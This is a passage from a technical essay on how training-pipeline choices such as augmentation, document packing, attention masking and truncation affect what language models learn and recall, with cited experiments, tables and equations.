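| Cue | Constant: in every view of a review that has it | Frequent: in many reviews | Simple: easy to detect | Predictive: usually right |
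|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating on the first line | No, a cut can remove it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bedbugs, mentioned in every paragraph | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the praise is sarcastic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "We" instead of "I" throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A network can fail to learn a reliable feature because it is rare in the training data. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) analyzes a two-layer network whose training examples each contain one fully reliable feature, either common or rare, and a patch of strong noise. The network learns the common features, but it fits the examples with rare features by memorizing their noise. Once it has fitted those examples, they provide little training signal for learning anything more. Augmentation that makes all the features equally common leads the network to learn the rare ones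 too. The proof requires an unusual activation function and a set training time.

In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues took a balanced dataset and added examples with the feature in one particular position. At moderate noise levels, accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell, even though the added examples were correct.

The sarcasm is a problem of simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained small networks on artificial data with two cues, both present in every example. One was right 90% of the time and the other less often. When the researchers made the less accurate cue much stronger in the input, the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. (The paper's term for ease of extraction is "availability",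 which is different from how often a cue is visible.)

They also found that, in pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, ResNet-18 leaned toward the larger shape even when that shape's color was the less reliable cue. Texture usually covers more of a photo than an outline does, so it could have an advantage without any cropping. That would fit the finding that most of the texture preference remained with center crops.

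The design of convolutional networks may also make local cues easier to learn. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that very wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual rapid growth in the number of examples needed for larger inputs, provided the answer depends only on small neighborhoods of the input.

In practice, these properties are hard to vary one at a time. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learned a misleading cue more readily the more closely it correlated with the correct label, so a cue's predictiveness also affects how easily a network learns it.

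Constancy is probably the hardest property to isolate, and Shen and colleagues came closest to a clean test. They took small photos of cats and dogs and added a row of random pixels to some, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. A network that relied on this row did worse on test photos without it. When they shifted the row by up to two pixels in each epoch and left the rest of the photo unchanged, test accuracy improved, including in setups where the row never left its half of the image.

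In those setups the row remained as predictive and as frequent as before. Its exact position now varied, but it always fell in the upper half, a regularity that was apparently harder to learn. Making a cue less constant can therefore reduce a network's reliance on it without making it less informative. However, the effect seems to depend partly on how simple the cue is to learn, and the experiment covers one artificial cue in 32-by-32-pixel images.

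### What augmentation isolates

The usual explanation of augmentation is that it teaches a network which differences don't matter. The theory of Chen and colleagues makes this precise for transformations that form a group, which means, among other things, that each one has another that undoes it. They assume that transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, so that a rotated photo is as likely to show a bird as an unrotated one. The variance of any quantity $f$ computed from the data then splits in two:

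$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\big]$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over all transformations. It has the same mean as $f$ but lacks the second term, so averaging removes noise without introducing an error. If the distributions match only approximately, averaging does introduce an error, and augmentation helps only if the drop in variance outweighs that error.

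Crops don't fit this theory well, because nothing can restore the pixels a crop removes, and a crop covering 8% of a photo doesn't look like a typical photo. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), an information-theoretic analysis, also defines invariance through groups, but states that its results can be extended to other transformations.

For networks that learn without labels, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a result much closer to the idea of constancy. They suppose that hidden variables of two kinds generate each image. "Content" is whatever the augmentation never changes, and "style" is whatever it may change. A network $g$ then learns by minimizing

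$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x))$$

where $x$ is an image and $\tilde x$ an augmented view of it. The first term pulls the two representations together. The entropy $H$ measures how widely the representations spread out, which keeps the network from representing every image identically. The best solution captures all the information about content and nothing else.

The augmentations alone determine what counts as content. If none of them changes the background color, then background color is content, even if no one wants the network to learn it.

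The proof assumes that the hidden variables are continuous, that each image determines them uniquely, that every style variable has some chance of changing, and that training finds the best solution with unlimited data. To see what happens in practice, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of objects in varying positions and colors. Cropping doesn't change the kind of object, so the kind of object should count as content. But after training the network with small crops alone, the researchers could predict the background color perfectly from its representation and the kind of object only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. When they added color distortion, so that the background color also varied, accuracy on the kind of object rose to 100%.

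Staying constant across views does not guarantee that a network will learn a regularity. The kind of object was already constant across views, but the network learned it only after the augmentation disrupted an easier cue that was also constant.

A model's behavior on altered inputs may also be a poor guide to its behavior on unaltered ones. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained image networks with different augmentations and compared how they responded internally to 10,000 unaltered test images. Strengthening an augmentation moved the responses along a smooth path, and different augmentations moved them in different directions. Weak augmentation changed the responses about as much as using a different random seed did.

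### Why text views are different

Cutting or rewriting a text changes the tokens the model has to predict as well as its input, because those tokens come from the text itself. In image classification, by contrast, a photo cropped to a leopard's flank keeps the label "leopard".

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of target can matter in linear models. A model that predicts a fixed label from an altered input can learn to ignore irrelevant variation either from augmentation that closely imitates that variation or from enough data. A model that reconstructs the original input from the altered one needs augmentation that matches the irrelevant variation well enough, however much data it has. Next-token prediction differs even more from the labeled case, because its target comes from the altered text and not the original. The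 theorems don't cover next-token prediction, but they are a reason not to assume that results about labeled images carry over to it.

A language model trained on paraphrases has to predict their wording, whereas an image classifier trained on blurred photos doesn't have to reproduce the blur. The language model incurs a loss for each word it fails to predict, so it can't discard style as the network in the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues does. Varied wording may still teach the model that a fact doesn't depend on a particular phrase.

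A text view also contains many predictions, each with a different amount of context. In a window of $T$ tokens, only about $1-d/T$ of the predictions have enough context to draw on something $d$ tokens back. The same formula gives the chance that two tokens $d$ apart share a window when the cuts fall at random. Adjacent words almost always share one. In the tide-gauge article, 1,600 tokens separate the definition of MSL from its later use, so the two would share a window about 22% of the time with a 2,048-token window and about 80% of the time with an 8,192-token window.

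Ordinary language-model training thus has something like a built-in random crop, which makes nearby text a more constant guide than distant text. As with the two cues, a capable model can still use the definition when it is there.

Shifting the cut points also fits the assumptions of Chen and colleagues better than any other text alteration. They compare augmentation to adding every shifted copy of a time series whose statistics stay the same over time. A long stream of shuffled documents is roughly such a series, because a window starting at one token is about as typical as one starting at the next.

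The number of views differs too. The ResNet-50 in the crop experiments usually trained for 90 epochs, which gave it 90 views of each photo. *Olmo 3* had a single planned epoch. The augmented loss still describes single-epoch training on average, because making a different random cut in each of a million documents also averages over cuts. But if a document appears only once, the model never trains on the same passage both with and without its opening.

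Views of the same content are then often separate documents. The year the tide gauge was built might appear in the magazine article, in another journalist's retelling and on a page about the town's history. The year stays constant across them, while the wording and surrounding text vary.

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, give some reason to think a few views could be enough. They study classical statistical estimators that fit a function from a space of dimension $r$, in which the functions unaffected by the transformations form a smaller space of dimension $r_{\text{inv}}$. A random sample of roughly $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ transformations gives the full statistical benefit, however many transformations exist. With dimensions of 1,000 and 50, that would be on the order of 20 transformations. But exact invariance requires every transformation if the class of functions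 is sufficiently rich.

The documents about a subject aren't a random sample of the ways to write about it. Three newspapers that copy the same press release keep its phrasing constant as well as its facts. If a subject comes up only in legal documents, the model never gets a view of it in ordinary prose. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a learned representation contained almost no information about style when all the hidden variables were independent. It contained more when the content variables were correlated with one another and the style variables were too, and it contained most of the style information when style also depended on content. Engineers choose the crop settings for a photo collection, but no engineer chose which features of these documents vary together.

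There is a theory in which natural variation of this kind is enough. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

A model that predicts $y$ well then has to infer the concepts $c$ from the context. Under further conditions, including that the text nearly determines the concepts, the model's internal representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context. Documents with the same $c$ but different wording would serve as views, and the concepts would stay constant across them.

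However, the equation leaves out any direct link between the context and the next token. In real text, an opening bracket predicts a closing one whatever the topic, and "Yours" predicts "faithfully". Liu and colleagues place few restrictions on what a concept can be, so such patterns could count as concepts too. But then a model could satisfy the theorem by learning superficial regularities as well as deep ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which the model would follow when they conflict.

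## Packing: which documents share a training sequence

Packing put the soup recipe before the tide-gauge article in the same training sequence, so the model can use the recipe when predicting the article's text unless a mask blocks cross-document attention. If the pipeline repacks the documents so that a different one precedes the article in every epoch, only the article stays the same, but if it packs them once and reuses the sequences, the same recipe precedes the article every time.

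In small experiments, this difference strongly affects how accurately a model later recalls its documents. It is much less clear whether it matters in large training runs.

### Choosing neighbors and blocking them

The tide-gauge example used concatenate-and-split packing (one long stream, cut at fixed intervals), which Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing*, describe as the most widely adopted method. Zhu and colleagues write a packed sequence as

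$$C=\operatorname{Trunc}(d_1)\oplus d_2\oplus\cdots\oplus d_{n-1}\oplus\operatorname{Trunc}(d_n)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts and $\operatorname{Trunc}$ cuts one to fit. Only the first and last documents can be incomplete. If the documents were in random order, the neighbors are usually unrelated.

Engineers can also search the collection for similar documents and pack them next to each other. Zhu and colleagues did this with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share. The tide-gauge article might then come right after the retelling in another journalist's words, and the model could copy the year of construction from the retelling instead of recalling it.

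Whatever the neighbors are, intra-document masking stops the model from using them. Written out, the mask is

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i \text{ and positions } i, j \text{ are in the same document}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The plain causal mask has only the condition $j\le i$. The table shows a six-token sequence that holds two documents, "Salt the broth" and "Tides turn twice". Each row shows which tokens one position can attend to. A filled circle marks a connection that both masks allow, and an empty circle marks one that only the causal mask allows.

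| | Salt | the | broth | Tides | turn | twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | ● | | | | | |
| the | ● | ● | | | | |
| broth | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Tides | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | | |
| turn | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | |
| twice | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |

The causal mask allows 21 connections and the intra-document mask allows 12. When the model predicts "turn" after "Tides", the causal mask lets it use the whole instruction about the broth, while the intra-document mask lets it use only "Tides". With the intra-document mask, the second document contributes almost the same loss as it would in a sequence of its own, so it hardly matters which documents share its sequence.

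### New partners and fixed partners

*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) compares changing a document's neighbors with keeping them the same. It uses HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, to tell whether *Dallas 362* or *Revenge of the Barbarians* has the younger director, a model needs the articles on both films and both directors. Each question comes with a list of articles, including distractors that are on topic but don't help answer it.

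The team continued next-token training of three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) on these articles until the training loss stopped improving. Some runs put one article in each sequence, and others packed together articles from the same question's list. The team then fine-tuned each model to answer questions from memory by writing out the articles it needed and then giving the answer.

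Precision is the share of recalled titles that belong to articles the question requires. The hallucination rate is the share of those correct titles for which the model gets the article's content wrong. Accuracy is the share of final answers that another language model judges correct. A model can hallucinate an article's content and still answer correctly. On the question about the directors, Gemma 2 2B recalled all four titles and gave the right answer, but it put one director's birth year at 1966 instead of 1976 and invented parts of his career.

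In the main comparison, Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same articles in four ways. Three of them put two articles in each sequence and let the model use the first when predicting the second.

| Training sequences | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA hallucination rate | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | 2WikiMultiHopQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article each | 58.6% | 15.5% | 69.8% | 9.2% |
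| Two articles, new partners each epoch | 63.7% | 11.1% | 75.1% | 2.0% |
| Two articles, fixed partners and order | 57.0% | 32.9% | 69.6% | 12.6% |
| Two articles, fixed partners, order reshuffled each epoch | 61.2% | 14.9% | 73.2% | 3.8% |

The model answered more questions correctly and recalled articles more faithfully when each article was paired with a different one each epoch than when it trained on single articles. When the pairs stayed fixed, accuracy was no better than with single articles, and the hallucination rate on HotpotQA more than doubled. Reshuffling the order within fixed pairs recovered most of the lost performance. The articles and the model were the same throughout, so the differences are purely, or almost purely, an effect of the pipeline.

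The benefit of packing also depended on cross-document attention. With two articles per sequence and 32 sequences per batch, Prato and colleagues measured HotpotQA accuracy of 63.7% when they allowed this attention and 61.2% when they blocked it. With 64 sequences per batch, accuracy was 65.7% with it allowed and 60.3% with it blocked, compared with 60.1% for single articles.

At the smaller batch size, a batch of 32 pairs contains 64 articles. If the articles in a pair cannot draw on each other, training on them is almost the same as training on 64 single articles. The blocked result should therefore be compared with the 60.1% that single articles scored at a batch size of 64. Comparing it with 58.6%, which makes half of the gain appear to survive the blocking, is slightly unfair. The blocked result differs from 60.1% by 1.1 points, a rough indication of how much accuracy varies between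 runs that should come out alike, so the 1.7 points that fixed partners lost on HotpotQA could be noise. The jump in hallucinations is much larger and is better evidence of harm.

The runs also differed in length. Each continued until its loss leveled off, which on HotpotQA at the smaller batch size took about 1.6 million article presentations for single articles and 1.9 million for pairs with changing partners. The extra training probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because the run on single articles in batches of 128 took 1.8 million presentations and still scored only 59.2%.

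Adding articles to each sequence helped only up to a point. With four articles per sequence, HotpotQA accuracy was 64.6% and the hallucination rate was 13.4%. With ten, accuracy fell to 57.7% and the hallucination rate rose to 47.4%, even though the articles were regrouped every epoch. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model's memories of individual articles may become entangled when it trains on many together. Randomly varying the number of articles per sequence made no clear difference.

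The larger models also benefited from pairs with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 64.3% to 72.3% on HotpotQA and from 66.5% to 77.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the comparison between fixed and changing partners covers only the smallest model.

### A neighbor as an accidental cue

Prato and colleagues suggest that always training on an article in the same context may make it harder to recall in other contexts. The idea of constancy across views makes this suggestion more specific, but that is an interpretation, and they did not measure it.

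Suppose the article on the director Giuseppe Vari always follows the one on *Dallas 362* in training. Both the Vari article's title and the preceding article then predict its text, and nothing in the training data favors one cue over the other. The model may tie part of its memory of Vari to *Dallas 362*. When a later question requires the Vari article and nothing about *Dallas 362* comes before it, the cue for that part of the memory is missing. Placing the Vari article after different documents each time prevents this, because only its title and its own text stay constant.

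The result for reshuffled order fits this explanation. Reshuffling puts each article first in its sequence about half the time, and the model then has to predict it without drawing on its partner. With reshuffling, the hallucination rate dropped back to about the level for single articles.

A more direct test would be to prompt the model with the article that shared the training sequence and measure whether the errors disappear. If the explanation is right, the errors should also be concentrated in articles that always came second in their sequence. Prato and colleagues report neither measurement.

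Changing the pairs every epoch might also help the model learn connections between the articles that a question requires. If a list contains ten articles and the pipeline pairs them at random each epoch, any two share a sequence in one epoch out of nine on average. Over enough epochs, the articles needed for a question will probably appear together. With fixed pairs, two given articles share a sequence either in every epoch or in none. This could explain why changing the pairs led to better precision (70.7% against 65.7%), but not why fixed pairs caused more hallucinations than no pairing at all.

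The fine-tuned models also have to write several articles in a row, as in a packed sequence, and this similarity may explain part of the advantage over single articles. But sequences with fixed partners have the same format, so the similarity can't explain the difference between fixed and changing partners.

### Neighbors in pretraining from scratch

Prato and colleagues started from finished models, but earlier work on which documents share a sequence was mostly about pretraining. Researchers tried either to make cross-document attention useful or to get rid of it. To make it useful, Shi, Min and colleagues grouped related documents together in *In-Context Pretraining* (2023), which worked better than packing documents at random. Zhao, Qu and colleagues found in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) that intra-document masking, which blocks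 cross-document attention, can improve performance on downstream tasks compared with the standard causal mask. The usual explanation is that text from unrelated documents is a distraction. *KORMo* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a Korean reasoning model. The average benchmark score was 44.5% with intra-document masking and 43.4% with the causal mask, so the developers adopted intra-document masking.

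Zhu and colleagues compared both approaches in one setup in their work on SkyLadder, a method for gradually lengthening the context window. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 30 billion tokens of web text, repeated roughly 3.3 times. The table gives average accuracy, for a window of 8,192 tokens, on nine ordinary benchmarks and on tasks with long inputs.

| Packing and mask | Ordinary benchmarks | Long inputs |
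|---|---|---|
| Random neighbors, causal mask | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Related neighbors, causal mask | 47.5% | 16.4% |
| Random neighbors, intra-document mask | 47.4% | 13.0% |

Masking and placing related documents together each added about one point on the ordinary benchmarks. Placing related documents together also helped with long inputs, perhaps because distant text was more often useful during training. Masking lowered the score on long inputs here, but raised it from 11.1% to 12.7% on a cleaner collection of web text.

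Zhu and colleagues also asked the models factual questions without giving them any documents. Masking cross-document attention raised the average score from 9.0% to 11.3%. For Prato and colleagues, whose task also required recall from memory, masking removed most or all of the benefit of packing. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues blocked attention between unrelated web pages, whereas Prato and colleagues blocked it between articles on connected subjects. Prato and colleagues did not test packing unrelated documents together, so their result does not justify leaving cross-document attention on in ordinary random packing.

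It isn't clear whether masking helps by removing distraction or by shortening the context. Under intra-document masking in these experiments, fewer than 1% of contexts reached the full 8,192 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that models with shorter windows generally did better on ordinary benchmarks however the documents were packed.

SkyLadder applies this idea with a mask that ignores document boundaries. The mask splits each sequence into blocks, and tokens attend only within their own block. The blocks start at 32 tokens and grow to the full window over about two thirds of training. When documents were packed at random, this raised the ordinary average from 46.3% to 50.0%, a larger gain than intra-document masking gave.

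That result doesn't fully separate the two explanations, though. A block of 32 tokens seldom contains more than one document, so early in training SkyLadder also removes most cross-document attention. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the schedule on the cleaner data, so that the blocks shrank instead of growing, the average was 52.6%, practically the same as the 52.5% without a schedule. A larger share of short contexts is therefore not enough by itself. Intra-document masking provides short contexts throughout training, so this result makes it less likely that they are the whole reason it works.

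Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) found something similar with medical records in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*. Their models, with about 50 million parameters, predict the next event in a patient's medical history. Each patient's record serves as a document, and the usual pipeline joins all the records into one stream. Without a mask, the models drew heavily on the previous patient's history just after the boundary between two patients. That history has no bearing on the next patient, so a model evidently doesn't learn to ignore irrelevant neighboring records completely.

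Blocking this attention produced small improvements in predicting outcomes such as death in hospital. Placidi and colleagues got a larger improvement by also sorting patients by record length and giving long records less weight. Compared with the unmasked stream, this raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 9.3%. Most of the extra gain probably came from the weights, because performance on the clinical tasks dropped when the team kept the sorting but sampled long records almost in proportion to their length. Weighting records is a choice about content, so only part of the improvement is evidence about packing.

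### What released models do

Developers of large models have not settled on one practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta blocked attention between documents in the same sequence, which had limited impact in standard pretraining but was important in continued pretraining on very long sequences. This evidence is useful because it comes from a much larger project than the controlled experiments, although the passage gives no scores.

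The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes packing documents without blocking attention between them. For the next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes masking attention between samples during pretraining and packing documents from different sources in a way that avoids cutting them. Which documents share a sequence then depends partly on how well their lengths fit together, not on their topics.

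DeepSeek doesn't explain the change, but longer sequences are a plausible reason. It pretrained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and later extended the model's window to 128,000, whereas V4's training sequences eventually reached a million. A million tokens would hold more than 300 articles as long as the one about the tide gauge. Under a causal mask, the last article would have all the others as context, which fits Meta's observation that masking matters most for long sequences.

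Ettinger and colleagues also masked attention between documents when they extended the *Olmo 3* context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The released diffusion language model *LLaDA2.0* (2025) uses such a mask too. It is trained to restore missing tokens from the text on both sides, so without a mask, unrelated documents before or after a missing token could influence the prediction.

If training uses intra-document masking throughout, the accidental-cue explanation does not apply, because the model cannot use neighboring documents to predict tokens. Packing then affects only where the pipeline cuts documents and which ones contribute to the same update.

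### Small collections and large pretraining runs

A fixed neighbor can become a reliable cue only if the model trains on the same pair repeatedly. Prato and colleagues made repeated passes over small collections, such as a version of 2WikiMultiHopQA with around 160,000 articles. In a run with billions of documents and a single planned epoch, like that of *Olmo 3*, most documents appear once, with one set of neighbors. Fixed and changing neighbors are then equivalent, and the model has little opportunity to memorize the combination.

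Some documents appear several times in such a run. If the software shuffles all the copies before joining documents into sequences, each copy will almost certainly have different neighbors. Large pretraining runs therefore resemble the condition with new partners by default, except that the neighbors are mostly unrelated.

The harmful case is more likely when a team trains for several epochs on a small collection and packs it only once. *Pico*, for example, cuts the stream into pieces before shuffling them, so a second pass over the same stored pieces would keep every pairing. Shuffling the documents again before joining them would break up the pairs. Shifting the cut points between epochs wouldn't, because the documents would stay in the same order.

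A company that adapts a model to its internal documents could easily run into this problem, as could a team that repeats a small set of synthetic documents in midtraining. Chat examples packed together in fine-tuning could also end up with fixed neighbors. The HotpotQA result suggests that in all of these cases, content would be harder to recall outside the context in which it always appeared. The same may not hold for habits or values, since every score in these experiments measures knowledge or skill.

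## Truncation: where documents are cut

When a model predicts a passage, packing determines which other documents it can use, and truncation determines how much of the passage's own document is available. In the tide-gauge article, for example, a cut separated the definition of MSL from the term's later use.

Truncation is the step in a text pipeline most like random image cropping, which also removes evidence without changing what the network has to predict. But a crop discards the rest of the photo for that epoch, while every piece of a cut document normally ends up in some training sequence. Truncation also harms only the predictions after the cut, because the model predicts each token from earlier ones. If a cut separates the definition of MSL from its later use, the model loses context for predicting the use but not the definition.

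### How often two passages stay together

Suppose cuts fall every $T$ tokens, starting from a random position. Take two tokens $d$ positions apart, with $d$ smaller than $T$. There are $d$ gaps between neighboring tokens on the way from one to the other, and a cut in any of these gaps separates the two. Among any $T$ consecutive gaps, exactly one contains a cut, and each gap is equally likely to be that one. The chance of separation is therefore $d/T$, which explains the formula used earlier for the tide-gauge article:

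$$P(\text{same sequence}) = 1-\frac{d}{T}$$

At distances of $T$ or more, the chance is zero.

| Distance between the passages | Window of 2,048 | Window of 8,192 | Window of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 90% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1,500 tokens | 27% | 82% | 98% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0% | 0% | 85% |

By the same reasoning, a document of $n$ tokens stays whole with probability $1-(n-1)/T$ if it fits in the window. Freeburg gives a median length of 388 tokens for documents in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and 77,297 tokens for the books in another collection. A web page of median length stays whole 81% of the time with a window of 2,048 tokens and 95% of the time with 8,192. The median book doesn't fit in either window. Longer windows have mostly solved truncation for ordinary web pages, but not for long documents.

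### What a model learns from missing evidence

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, use "grounding context" to mean the earlier text that a later statement depends on. If a cut removes that text, the model has to predict the statement without the context that supports it. In one of their examples, a Python program defines a variable in one training sequence and uses it in the next. Training on the second sequence rewards the model for using a name that isn't defined there. They suspected that this habit would carry over to cases where the definition is present, and that the model would ignore it and write a more familiar name.

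A simplified process illustrates the effect of truncation. A fair coin sets the first token to 0 or 1, and each later token matches the first with probability $p$. A model trained on whole sequences learns that the first token is the source of all the others, while a model trained on sequences without their first token treats whatever comes first as another unreliable copy. With $p=0.9$, the first model is 90% confident that the second token will match the first, but the other is only 82% confident, because two copies agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Its average loss on that token is about 8% higher. The gap shrinks as more copies appear, since they also provide evidence of the source's value.

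The second model never trains on a sequence that includes the source. In real training, many sequences include it, and a capable model could learn to rely on the source whenever it is present. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether cuts do much harm in practice.

### Best-fit packing

Ding and colleagues proposed a packing method that cuts a document only if it is longer than the window:

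1. Cut each document that exceeds the window into pieces of window length, plus a shorter last piece.
2. Sort all pieces and uncut documents from longest to shortest.
3. Put each one into the sequence with the least remaining space that can still hold it, or start a new sequence if none can.
4. Fill any leftover space with padding.

In their small example, the window is 8 tokens and the documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joining them and cutting every 8 tokens breaks three of the five documents. Best-fit packing breaks only the first, into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. The 2-token document fills the space after the 6-token piece, and the 3-token document fills the space after the 5-token document. Both methods produce four sequences.

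For the tide-gauge article, the method would put tokens 1–2,048 in one sequence and the rest in another. The definition of MSL would be in the same sequence as its later use, but the mistaken year and its correction would still be in different sequences.

The method requires very little extra computation. On web text with a window of 2,048 tokens, it produced 0.0024% more sequences than ordinary cutting and packed a billion documents in about three hours on a single processor thread.

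To measure the effect, Ding and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of code. In the table, "ordinary" means joining documents and cutting the combined text at fixed intervals.

| Test | Ordinary, 2,048 | Best-fit, 2,048 | Ordinary, 8,192 | Best-fit, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average of eight tests | 46.7% | 48.9% | 47.1% | 49.0% |
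| Answering from a passage with altered facts | 45.6% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Following an instruction that conflicts with memorized text | 35.6% | 41.6% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Common sense and factual recall, average of six tests | 64.4% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Programs correct on the first attempt | 17.5% | 18.3% | – | – |
| Generated programs with an undefined name (lower is better) | 9.5% | 4.0% | – | – |

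The pattern fits their explanation. The models improved most where they had to follow the text in front of them instead of their memory, and hardly at all where there was no such text. The gains in context following were also only about half as large with the longer window, which cuts fewer documents. (The two code rows come from different sets of programming problems.)

Among the results, the one on summaries comes closest to a change in behavior. When prompted for a three-sentence summary of a news article, the models with the shorter window wrote an average of 4.9 sentences if their training documents had been cut the ordinary way and 3.1 if best-fit packing had been used. The summaries were also more faithful to the article with best-fit packing. Best-fit packing also changes which documents share a sequence, so some of these differences could come from that rather than from where the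 documents are cut.

### What developers have adopted

Best-fit packing is now more widely used, though often in later training stages. Ettinger and colleagues kept ordinary cutting for the pretraining and midtraining of *Olmo 3*. They changed to best-fit packing when they lengthened the context window, and the switch substantially improved scores on long inputs. *EstLLM* (2026) uses it for continued pretraining on Estonian text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version that packs conversations without splitting any of them.

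Developers have also changed how they split documents longer than the window. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* describes cutting them between sentences, paragraphs or sections. *PRISM* (2026) allows the pieces to overlap, so some of the text before a cut appears again after it.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that when a model works as an agent, the record of its work usually defines the available tools, and the format for calling them, only once at the beginning. This matters for instruction-following because, after a cut, the later calls appear without the rules they follow. The report compares several packing methods on a bug-fixing task, measuring how similar the model's code change is to the correct one and what share of attempts produced no change.

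| Method | Documents cut | Similarity | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cutting | 30.2% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Restart the cut document in the next sequence | 17.8% | 17.2% | 35.8% |
| Pad instead of cutting | 0% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit | 0% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit, overlong documents split beforehand | 0% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit, overlong documents dropped | 0% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

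The table only partly supports the developers' conclusion that avoiding cuts steadily improves performance. Padding removed the cuts but barely changed similarity. The largest improvement came from changing how overlong documents were handled, and splitting them worked almost as well as dropping them. The zero for splitting apparently doesn't count the cuts made before packing. Dropping documents also changes what the data contains. None of the scores measures whether the model calls tools in the right format, so these results don't test the original concern about tool definitions.

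### Moving the cuts every epoch

Best-fit packing cuts an overlong document at the same points every time. Ordinary cutting does too if the pipeline reuses its stored sequences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes split-shuffle packing, which the AI company Reflection used to avoid this when pretraining its open-weight model Beam on sequences of about 16,000 tokens. The method cuts long documents into window-length pieces at new random points in each epoch, then shuffles the pieces across the whole dataset before packing them, so that one long document can't dominate several batches in a row.

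Making new cuts each epoch is the closest any of these methods comes to random cropping, since the model sees a repeated document cut in different places. If the cuts in each epoch are independent, two passages $d$ tokens apart share a sequence of length $T$ at least once in $k$ epochs with probability $1-(d/T)^k$. For passages 10,000 tokens apart and a window of 16,384, that is 39% after one epoch and 86% after four. With fixed cuts it would stay at 39%, because every epoch would put the same passages together.

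Reflection compared split-shuffle packing with a baseline in smaller training runs and reported smoother gradients, less variation in the loss and a small gain in computing efficiency, but gave no figures or measure of behavior. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) addresses the same problem of long documents by filling each sequence with the next stretch of text from randomly chosen documents. Its evidence also concerns training stability.

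Moving the cuts might also affect what a model memorizes. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on web text mixed with book excerpts that each filled a whole window and appeared up to 128 times. Given the first 500 tokens of an excerpt that had appeared 128 times, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 500 almost word for word, with an overlap score of 0.965. They then trained another model on the excerpts with the first 4,000 tokens replaced by unrelated text. When they prompted this model with the start of the remaining part, the score was 0.181, about the same as for unrelated texts.

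Repetition still made the correct continuation much easier for the second model to predict, but the model could no longer recite the passages. Xu and colleagues think that models use the first tokens in the window as an anchor for retrieving memorized text. Fixed cuts would provide the same anchor in every epoch, whereas moving the cuts would remove it. Their experiment changed both the position of the passage and the text before it, so it can't isolate the effect of position.

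### Cues that recur and cues that appear once

Freeburg's August 2026 study includes a measure called clean-window survival, the share of windows without structural markup, such as the symbols that mark headings and lists. Despite the name, it doesn't measure whether two passages survive a cut together.

For a set of narrative books packed into sequences of 8,192 tokens, survival was 0.033 with the markup and 0.888 without it, so nearly every sequence from the marked books contained at least one such symbol. Survival without the markup was below 1 only because about 11% of the sequences run from one book into the next.

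Even the unmarked version keeps its chapter titles as plain lines, so the boundaries are still easy to spot. To test whether this matters, Freeburg gave five base models the same prose after a marked heading, a plain heading or no heading. Deleting the heading made the following prose harder for all five to predict. Changing only the heading's notation made no measurable difference to how much they gained from distant context. In *Moby-Dick*, the effect of deletion was greatest in the first 16 tokens after the boundary and disappeared within about a thousand tokens.

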